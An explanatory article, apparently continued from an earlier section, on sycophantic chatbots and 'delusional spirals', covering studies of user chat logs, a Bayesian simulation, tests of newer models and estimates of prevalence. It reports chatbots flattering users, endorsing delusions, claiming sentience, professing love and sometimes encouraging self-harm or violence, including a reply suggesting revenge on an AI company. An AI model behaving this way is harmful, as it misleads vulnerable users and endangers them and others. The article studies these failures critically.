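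*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar case. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Like Brooks, he carried on even after he came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him.

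Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user grows more confident of a false belief as the chatbot supports it. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes that the user typically starts with ordinary use, then looks for patterns and reassurance, and ends up with fixed beliefs and the chatbot as their only confidant.

### What 19 users' chat logs contain

Journalists choose cases like these because they are striking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns in the chat logs of 19 users, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

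In nine of the logs, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light. Nine logs included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with that character after it wrote love letters.

There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers had a language model do it. They first read samples of the logs and listed 53 behaviours to look for, which they then cut to 28. Each behaviour, or code, has a written definition with examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or higher counted as a match for most codes, but the cutoff was 9 for the most sensitive ones, such as encouraging self-harm.

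To check Gemini's labels, three members of the team independently judged each of 560 messages, 20 for each code. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Its kappa was 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' kappa with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.613, which suggests that the categories are unclear.

Gemini's mistakes were lopsided, though. It flagged 116 messages that the human majority rejected and missed only 8 that they accepted. Some codes did far worse than others, so it makes sense to read each result alongside its check:

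| Behaviour | Share of messages, averaged across users | Flagged messages in the check that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
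| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The samples are tiny, but the figure for grand significance could easily be more than double the true one. The figure for claims of sentience looks much more reliable, and such claims appeared in all but one of the logs.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. (The figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80%.) This count is broad, since it includes messages that only summarise what the user said, which a good therapist also does.

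Moore and colleagues also examined which messages were followed by longer conversations. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to return it and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These are correlations, so a declaration of love may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to receive one.

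The most alarming results concern users who expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had flagged for such thoughts, and kept 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her at his side.

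Those percentages are much less reliable than they look. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The researchers verified the users' messages but relied on Gemini to label the chatbot's replies. In the check, humans confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies it had flagged as encouraging violence. Another passage in the paper gives 17% instead of 33.3%. Still, even a few such replies are a serious failure. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

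The sample limits what anyone can conclude about chatbots in general. The participants were volunteers who reported psychological harm, or relatives who reported it for them. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation where Brooks now works, and he helped the researchers find participants. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every log contains delusional talk, and nobody can tell from the study how often chatbots lead people into it. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm. If their chatbots flattered them equally often, flattery alone wouldn't explain much of the harm.

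### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

A chatbot that endorses a delusion may only be echoing a user who would have come to believe the same thing without it. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in essentially the same logs to look for the chatbot's influence on the user and the user's influence on the chatbot.

Their statistical model estimates the odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message gives those odds a push, and the push fades as the conversation goes on:

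log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + pushes from the user's earlier messages + pushes from the chatbot's earlier messages

The model includes four kinds of influence, because the user and the chatbot can each affect the other and themselves. The researchers fitted it once with all four and once without the chatbot's influence on the user. The version without that influence predicted the users' messages clearly worse, which is evidence against the idea that the chatbot only echoes the user.

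The user's influence on the chatbot was the strongest at first, but it halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence on its later ones, and this influence took about two and a half of the chatbot's own turns to halve. Over the logs as a whole, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would also be delusional.

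This fits the way a chatbot works, since its own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Longreads' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps spinning after a sharp shove from the user.

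Better prediction doesn't prove cause, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. If a user is sleeping less and becoming manic, that could affect both what he writes and what the chatbot writes back. A conversation about telepathy also tends to stay on telepathy for a while for ordinary reasons. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

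Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot user because a simulation harms nobody. The simulated user is an "ideal Bayesian", who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. If a flattering chatbot can mislead even this user, careless thinking can't fully explain why real people are drawn into delusions.

Suppose that she is unsure about vaccines. Let H = 1 mean that they are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. In the simulation the truth is H = 1. Each round of conversation has four steps:

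1. The user voices an opinion, H\*, at random and in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks up k relevant facts, D<sub>1</sub> to D<sub>k</sub>. Any of them can point either way, but each is more likely to point towards the truth.
3. The chatbot chooses a reply, ρ. With probability π it flatters, which means that it makes whichever claim most increases her belief in what she just said, true or not: ρ = argmax p(H = H\* | ρ). Otherwise, with probability 1 − π, it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the facts at random.
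4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule: p(H | ρ) ∝ p(ρ | H) × p(H). In words, her new belief in each possibility is proportional to her old belief multiplied by how likely that reply would be if the possibility were true.

The chatbot supports whatever the user says in each round, whether she says vaccines are dangerous or safe. It has no goal of convincing her that they are dangerous.

In the simulations the chatbot looks up two facts per round. Each points to safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. An alarming fact therefore has probability 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. A user who trusts the chatbot to be impartial will multiply her odds on danger, after each alarming message, by

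(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

A reassuring message divides the odds by the same amount. She starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. After three more alarming messages than reassuring ones, her odds are 1.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77%. After six they are about 11 to 1, or 92%. She needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% sure, and she passes that after twelve. Brooks exchanged three times that many messages with ChatGPT before it told him he had pierced the veil.

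Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. Flattery in only 10% of rounds made it significantly more common, and constant flattery led to it in half of all conversations. A constantly flattering chatbot passes on no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she voiced first.

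The researchers also tried a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user too, but less often at every level. Flattery does more damage because the user's opinion shapes the reply, which then strengthens that opinion.

### Would honesty or a warning help?

Preventing a chatbot from making false claims may not stop it from misleading users. Chandra and colleagues tested a flattering chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which of the two to mention. It misled the trusting user less often than the flatterer that could lie, but still significantly more often than an impartial chatbot, even when it flattered in only 10% of rounds.

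An impartial chatbot reports an alarming fact 40% of the time, whatever the user believes. When she says vaccines are dangerous, the truthful flatterer reports an alarming fact if at least one of its two facts is alarming. Both are reassuring with probability (3/5)<sup>2</sup>, or 36%, so it reports an alarming fact in the other 64% of rounds. When she says vaccines are safe, it has to report an alarming fact only if both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

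At the start, when she is equally likely to say either, those two figures average 40%, and the truthful flatterer is no worse than the impartial chatbot. The difference appears once she starts to lean. If the chatbot flatters in every round, the numbers imply that the average message pulls her back towards the truth until her belief reaches about 71%, and pushes her further away after that. Three net confirmations early on are enough to take her past that point, and they can easily happen by chance.

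The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues gave her full knowledge of the chatbot's possible strategies, so that in each round she estimated both the truth about vaccines and how much the chatbot flatters. Spirals became much rarer at every level of flattery. But when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that the rate fell again, because heavy flattery is easy to spot, and a user who spots it stops learning anything from the chatbot. The paper cites an earlier measurement of 50% to 70% for several leading models, which is around the point where the danger to a warned user begins to fall.

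Combining the remedies still made spirals rarer than they were for a trusting user. Oddly, though, a warned user fared worse with a chatbot that flattered with true statements than with one that lied, probably because carefully chosen facts are harder to detect than inventions. Real people have another weakness that the ideal user lacks. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some participants who noticed a chatbot's flattery didn't mind it, and some even liked it.

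The model leaves out friends, search engines and second chatbots, though a second chatbot is what ended Brooks's episode. It also leaves out tiredness, loneliness and fear. Its user starts by giving the idea a 50% chance of being true, which is reasonable for someone with vague worries about a vaccine but not for someone wondering whether he has broken all the world's encryption. If she started at one in a thousand, she would need 29 net confirmations instead of 12, and she would hardly ever raise the idea for the chatbot to confirm. Chandra and colleagues report that more sceptical starting beliefs lower all the rates but leave the pattern the same.

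The simulated chatbot is also simpler than a real one. It flatters whatever the user says now and doesn't have earlier replies to stay consistent with, although that consistency was the strongest influence in the real logs. A real chatbot might keep affirming a false belief even when the user doubts it, as ChatGPT did each time Brooks asked whether he was crazy. The simulation proves that flattery can produce a spiral in a careful thinker, but it doesn't measure how many real spirals happen that way.

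### How newer models respond

OpenAI designed GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, to flatter users less. According to Milton, the company says that later work with more than 170 mental health experts cut improper responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. Independent researchers have since run their own tests.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations to newer models. They took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. At each user message, they gave the model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They then continued the conversation with the original chatbot's reply, so that every model responded to the same conversations. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to judge the replies against 16 of the behaviours from the earlier study.

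In the original excerpts, 86.2% of the judged replies contained delusional material, a category that includes claims of sentience. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 15.6%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked the excerpts for being bad. When they tested GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure was only 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and still large. GPT-5.4 also encouraged harm in fewer than 1% of the relevant replies and discouraged it in 63.2%, compared with 25% in the originals.

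Other companies' models varied widely. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 produced delusional material about 70% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 64.1% of the time. A company's larger model wasn't reliably safer than its smaller one. Replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond about twice as often as those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference, and sometimes it included an excuse for such replies. In one case, the reasoning was that the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had made it alive.

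The models did worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Real delusional spirals run to thousands of messages, and ChatGPT's memory of past chats, which the test leaves out, could add to the effect. On the other hand, the test starts each model in the middle of a conversation that another chatbot has already derailed, so it can't show whether the model would have objected earlier.

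Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, started from the first day. They wrote 30 messages from an imaginary user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and sent one a day to each of 15 models. He begins by asking whether companies track his data. By the second week he suspects that someone is manipulating his friends and colleagues, and he goes on to slide into psychosis, with the AI itself as part of his delusion. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated his state as a possible mental health problem. These are some of the results:

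| Model | First raised a mental health explanation | Settled on it | Days on which it advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

As the user got worse, the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 became more and more supportive, but they kept discussing his suspicions on his terms. GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but offered itself as the helper, which is awkward when the chatbot is part of the delusion.

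Sterna and colleagues also fault Claude Haiku 4.5, for the opposite reason. It sent the user elsewhere on day 3, when he had only slept badly and worried that someone was watching him through his devices. Many such experiences pass, and people in the early stages of psychosis often need encouragement before they will accept help, so a chatbot that immediately sends them elsewhere may lose them. That is plausible, but no real patient took part, so the study can't show whether sending someone elsewhere early does more harm than a month of sympathetic agreement, though agreement seems worse. Each model also had only one conversation, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so he could never act on good advice.

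*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a possible safeguard in which software scores the user's messages for delusion-related language and gives the running score to the chatbot, which adjusts its reply. In simulated conversations, this reduced the growth of such language. The safeguard would at least address the problem that each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole becomes harmful.

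None of these tests shows how the better replies would affect a person. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting someone's delusion is often ineffective.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers usually call these episodes "AI psychosis". Sterna and colleagues credit the term to the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who asked in 2023 whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. "AI psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis, and specialists object to both words.

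Psychosis usually involves more than delusions. Patients may also hallucinate, think and speak in a disorganised way, and struggle to function. Many reports about chatbots mention only false beliefs, so Moore and colleagues write of "AI delusions", a term for a symptom rather than an illness. Even "delusion" may be too strong a word for some cases. The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Brooks held his belief for nearly three weeks while ChatGPT kept supplying apparent evidence for it, but he gave it up within about half an hour once Gemini argued against it. He looks more like the misled but rational user in Chandra's simulation than like someone with a fixed belief.

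The word fits other members of Brooks's support group better. Joe Alary, also from the Toronto area, came to believe he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. He lost 60 pounds, spent more than $25,000 on computer equipment and ended up in a psychiatric ward after his therapist told the police he sounded manic. Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder, applied to be pope after ChatGPT called him a visionary physicist.

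The "AI" in the term implies that chatbots cause the psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because doctors have seen intensive chatbot use and psychotic symptoms occur together but haven't established that one causes the other. For the wider range of effects, including those too mild to count as illness, it proposes "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation", a more careful term that is unlikely to be widely adopted.

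Sceptics point out that people have always built their delusions out of the technology of the day. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio and television. On this view, someone who was going to become psychotic in 2025 would naturally become psychotic about ChatGPT. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers the user. It can tell a frightened man that he is right to think he is under surveillance, or draft his letters to the security services.

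Clinical data don't yet show whether chatbots cause new cases of psychosis. Sterna and colleagues cite a study of a large medical centre in which an unusually high share of the AI-related cases were first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots could be setting off new illness, but people at the start of a psychosis, who don't yet know what is wrong, may also be especially likely to ask a chatbot about it.

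Mehta and colleagues favour a middle position. Mildly delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population, and they become a clinical problem when a person grows preoccupied with them and certain of them. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees could increase both the preoccupation and the certainty in someone who was already vulnerable, even if it did not introduce the idea. It can also interfere with treatment. Doctors prescribed mood stabilisers for Alary, and he refused to take them after his chatbot endorsed his doubts.

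## How common are these harms?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people chatbots have harmed. To calculate a rate, researchers would have to count the people harmed, using one definition of harm, and divide by the number of people who used a chatbot. The cases described so far don't allow either step, because most became known only when a user or relative chose to report them.

### Why case counts don't give a rate

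Lawsuits go through a similar filter. A death can become one of the 33 cases in the San Francisco proceeding only if someone finds the conversations and a lawyer thinks the case is worth bringing. Most families never search a dead relative's chat history, and those that do may prefer to keep it private.

Incident databases mostly collect what journalists have already reported. For May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed 11 incidents under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks, and 19 under failures in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, such as invented citations. These counts are poor evidence that chatbots harm formal records more than people, because a judge who spots an invented case says so in public, while a conversation about suicide usually stays on someone's phone. The database's editors acknowledge the effect of news coverage, writing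 that deepfake scams are "prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends".

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor built from news articles, which held about 14,857 incidents and hazards in May 2026. One entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), records the publication of a Danish study, described below, rather than an incident. The study found 38 patients, but a count of entries would count them as one. The entry also states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness, which the Danish researchers took care not to claim.

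The Human Line Project, the support organisation where Allan Brooks works, has gathered hundreds of accounts. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, it collects chat logs from people who have suffered some kind of AI-related psychosis. The total depends heavily on how many people have heard of the organisation, so it would rise after a television report even if nobody new had been harmed.

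### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's conversations, so it can at least look for the same signs in all of them. It published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Even the tiny shares it reported amount to many people, because ChatGPT has so many users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number at 800 million a week. By February 2026 it had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

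| Possible sign in a given week | Share of active users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The February update gave no new shares, so the last column uses the old ones, which may have changed. The rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign.

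To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. The company warned that the results "may change materially" as its methods improve, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms.

When a condition is rare, false alarms can greatly inflate estimates of how common it is. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 users are psychotic or manic in a given week. A good detector might catch 40 of them and wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the other users, or about 100 people. It would then report 140 cases, or 0.14%, nearly three times the true share, and most of those cases would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's post doesn't give its detector's error rates. A detector can also undercount by missing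 people who hide their distress or express it in unusual words.

Even a perfect detector would only count people in trouble. A man who tells ChatGPT that he plans to kill himself may have made the plan before he opened the app, and ChatGPT may then give him a good answer. Counting the bad answers would come closer to measuring harm. OpenAI cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate in real conversations before or after the cut. If one reply in ten was unsatisfactory before, the rate after the cut would be 3.5%; if it was one in ten thousand, the rate would be 0.0035%.

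Anthropic and the University of Toronto came closer to counting bad conversations in a study of 1.5 million exchanges with Claude, which Stephen (2026), in *Can the Human Line Project, a Nonprofit, Solve AI Delusion, Psychosis?*, describes through a Sky News report. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, which includes cases where the chatbot distorts a user's view of reality. They found severe disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*

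It is difficult to convert a share of conversations into a share of users. Someone who talks to a chatbot three times a day has about a thousand conversations a year. If severe cases occurred once in a thousand conversations and were spread evenly, that user would have one about once a year. If they were concentrated in a small group of users, hardly anyone else would ever have one. Concentration seems much more likely, because delusional spirals run to hundreds or thousands of messages with the same person.

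### How many of these people would be in trouble anyway?

More than a million people a week discuss suicidal plans with a chatbot, which is alarming, though suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% say they made a plan.

Those figures are yearly and OpenAI's are weekly, so they can't be compared directly. If everyone in the 5% had suicidal thoughts in just one week of the year, about 0.1% of adults would have them in an average week (5% ÷ 52). If the thoughts lasted ten weeks, the share would be about 1%. If 1.5% of adults make a suicide plan each year, the same calculation gives 0.03% to 0.3% a week.

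OpenAI's 0.15% is inside both ranges. The match is rough, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and people don't tell a chatbot everything, but the figure is about what one might see if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's state of mind and some suicidal users mentioned how they felt.

A weekly share of 0.15% is also about what one might see if ChatGPT were doing considerable damage. If the chatbot raised the number of users with suicidal plans by a tenth, the share would rise from roughly 0.136% to 0.15%. Among 900 million users, that would be more than 120,000 additional people in a week, but a comparison this crude could not detect the difference. It would be equally hard to detect the effect if the chatbot talked the same number of people out of their plans.

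The figure for psychosis and mania has the same weakness. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, about four times OpenAI's 0.07%, though many of those people are well in a given week or don't use ChatGPT. Milder illness is far more common. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that 23.4% of US adults had some mental illness in the past year.

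### What psychiatric records contain

Psychiatrists can instead look for harm by starting with patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist behind the term "AI psychosis", and two colleagues searched the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 inhabitants had contact with these services, and staff wrote more than 10 million notes about them.

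The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings generated with ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read every note independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that a chatbot might have contributed to symptoms in 38 patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders.

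The Danish figure of 38 out of 53,974 psychiatric patients is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's share for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, because the Danish figure covers almost three years of patients and OpenAI's covers one week of ChatGPT users.

The true number of affected Danish patients could easily be higher. Nobody had systematically asked them about chatbots, so a case could turn up only if a patient mentioned using one and a clinician wrote it down. Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes came from staff becoming more aware of the technology. However, "might have contributed" is a weak criterion, and the researchers say they don't know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot.

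The American study is larger and stricter. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only the 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI. Seventeen of these had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The researchers judged from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in the remaining 28, or 0.013% of everyone receiving care.

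The gap between 0.07% and 0.013% narrows when only delusions are compared, because 11 of the Danish patients, or 0.02%, had them. Both studies suggest that recorded cases are rare among psychiatric patients, though the findings depend on what clinicians thought to ask.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which include the finding that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This comparison is mistaken because the first figure is a share of patients over three years and the second is a share of messages in a week, so their similarity doesn't show that the findings agree.

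Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits the model's reputation for flattery, but most of the cases would probably have come after the release whatever the model was like, because more than half of the study period followed it and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in those months.

Some clinicians see far more of these patients than the records suggest. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* inquiry to which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists responded. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated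 that year for violent felonies. Seven patients from one psychologist, compared with 28 from an entire medical centre in over three years, suggests that records miss cases when nobody asks patients about chatbot use. The comparison is imperfect, because a specialist in delusions meets more deluded people than other doctors do, and clinicians with a story to tell are more likely to answer a reporter.

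### How many people turn to chatbots for company or support?

Surveys can estimate the number of people exposed, which is also needed to calculate a rate. Their results vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

- Among American teenagers, 59% use ChatGPT for any purpose, according to Pew Research Center data reported by Scientific American. Google's Gemini and Meta AI are far behind, at 23% and 20%.
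- Roughly a third of American teenagers had used AI for emotional support, social interaction or romance, Common Sense Media found in 2025, as BGR reports.
- In a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, a quarter had used chatbots for mental health support, according to Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*.
- Up to 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, by RAND figures quoted in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*.
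- Surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States put the share using chatbots for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, published in October 2026. The American surveys covered only people who already used chatbots, so they naturally gave higher figures than a survey of the whole population would.

Support and companionship can also be a small part of what someone does with a chatbot. OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The company emphasises schoolwork. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), it said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This figure doesn't rule out other conversations, since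 the same teenager can ask about both algebra and a break-up.

None of these surveys measures harm, but they help in estimating how often chatbot use and mental illness would coincide by chance. The years from 18 to 21 are among the peak years for a first episode of psychosis. If 22% of people that age ask AI for mental health advice, then at least 22 in every 100 of those who become psychotic would probably have asked for it even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

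A newspaper story based only on a patient's chatbot messages can be convincing yet leave out other possible causes of the symptoms. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a British emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages from the previous three months in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold, a low fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, so doctors arranged extensive physical tests.

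### What the experiments found

Randomised trials deal with this problem. Researchers decide by lottery who uses which chatbot, so people who were already troubled should be spread evenly between the groups.

In the best-known trial, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They typed to it or talked to one of two ChatGPT voices, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or about whatever they liked. The researchers then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

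The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes, but how much people chose to use the chatbot did predict them. Clark (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, quotes the finding that heavier daily users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Because the trial didn't randomly assign how long people talked, it can't show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

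The trial also had no group that stayed off ChatGPT. Loneliness fell during the four weeks and people saw others less, but as *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out, the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effect from something like a change of season. The trial could also have missed a small effect. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a trial will usually detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations or more, but will often miss a smaller one. A standard deviation describes how much people typically differ from one another.

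In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had some of their 183 participants chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day, while a comparison group played word games. After 21 days, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. With groups of about 90, though, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for ten minutes a day. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like did report that it had affected their relationships more.

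The strongest trial result so far shows a benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the Therabot group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations depending on the condition, which is a large effect.

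A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing. Researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when necessary, which nobody does for someone using ChatGPT late at night. The trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot built for treatment can help, but much weaker evidence about a general assistant or a flirtatious companion. For two older therapy chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports possible benefits for depression and anxiety but calls the evidence preliminary.

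A month may also be too short for either harm or benefit to show. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study started with 1,182 users, but only 439 completed the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%, which helps only if they correctly modelled why people left. They also did not assign anyone to have a companion, so failing friendships could explain both the chatbot use and the unhappiness.

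A review by British researchers in *JMIR Mental Health* links emotional use of chatbots to addiction-like attachment, harmful advice and self-harm, but also to short-term reductions in loneliness, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*. According to the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The quoted passages of the review describe links, however, and most of the evidence does not establish causation.

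### Who seems to be at greater risk?

People with a serious mental illness are the group most clearly at risk. Østergaard argues that doctors already know enough to call chatbots risky for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He bases this on case reports and clinical notes, but advising a patient to be careful does little harm, so it requires less proof than a claim about how common the harms are.

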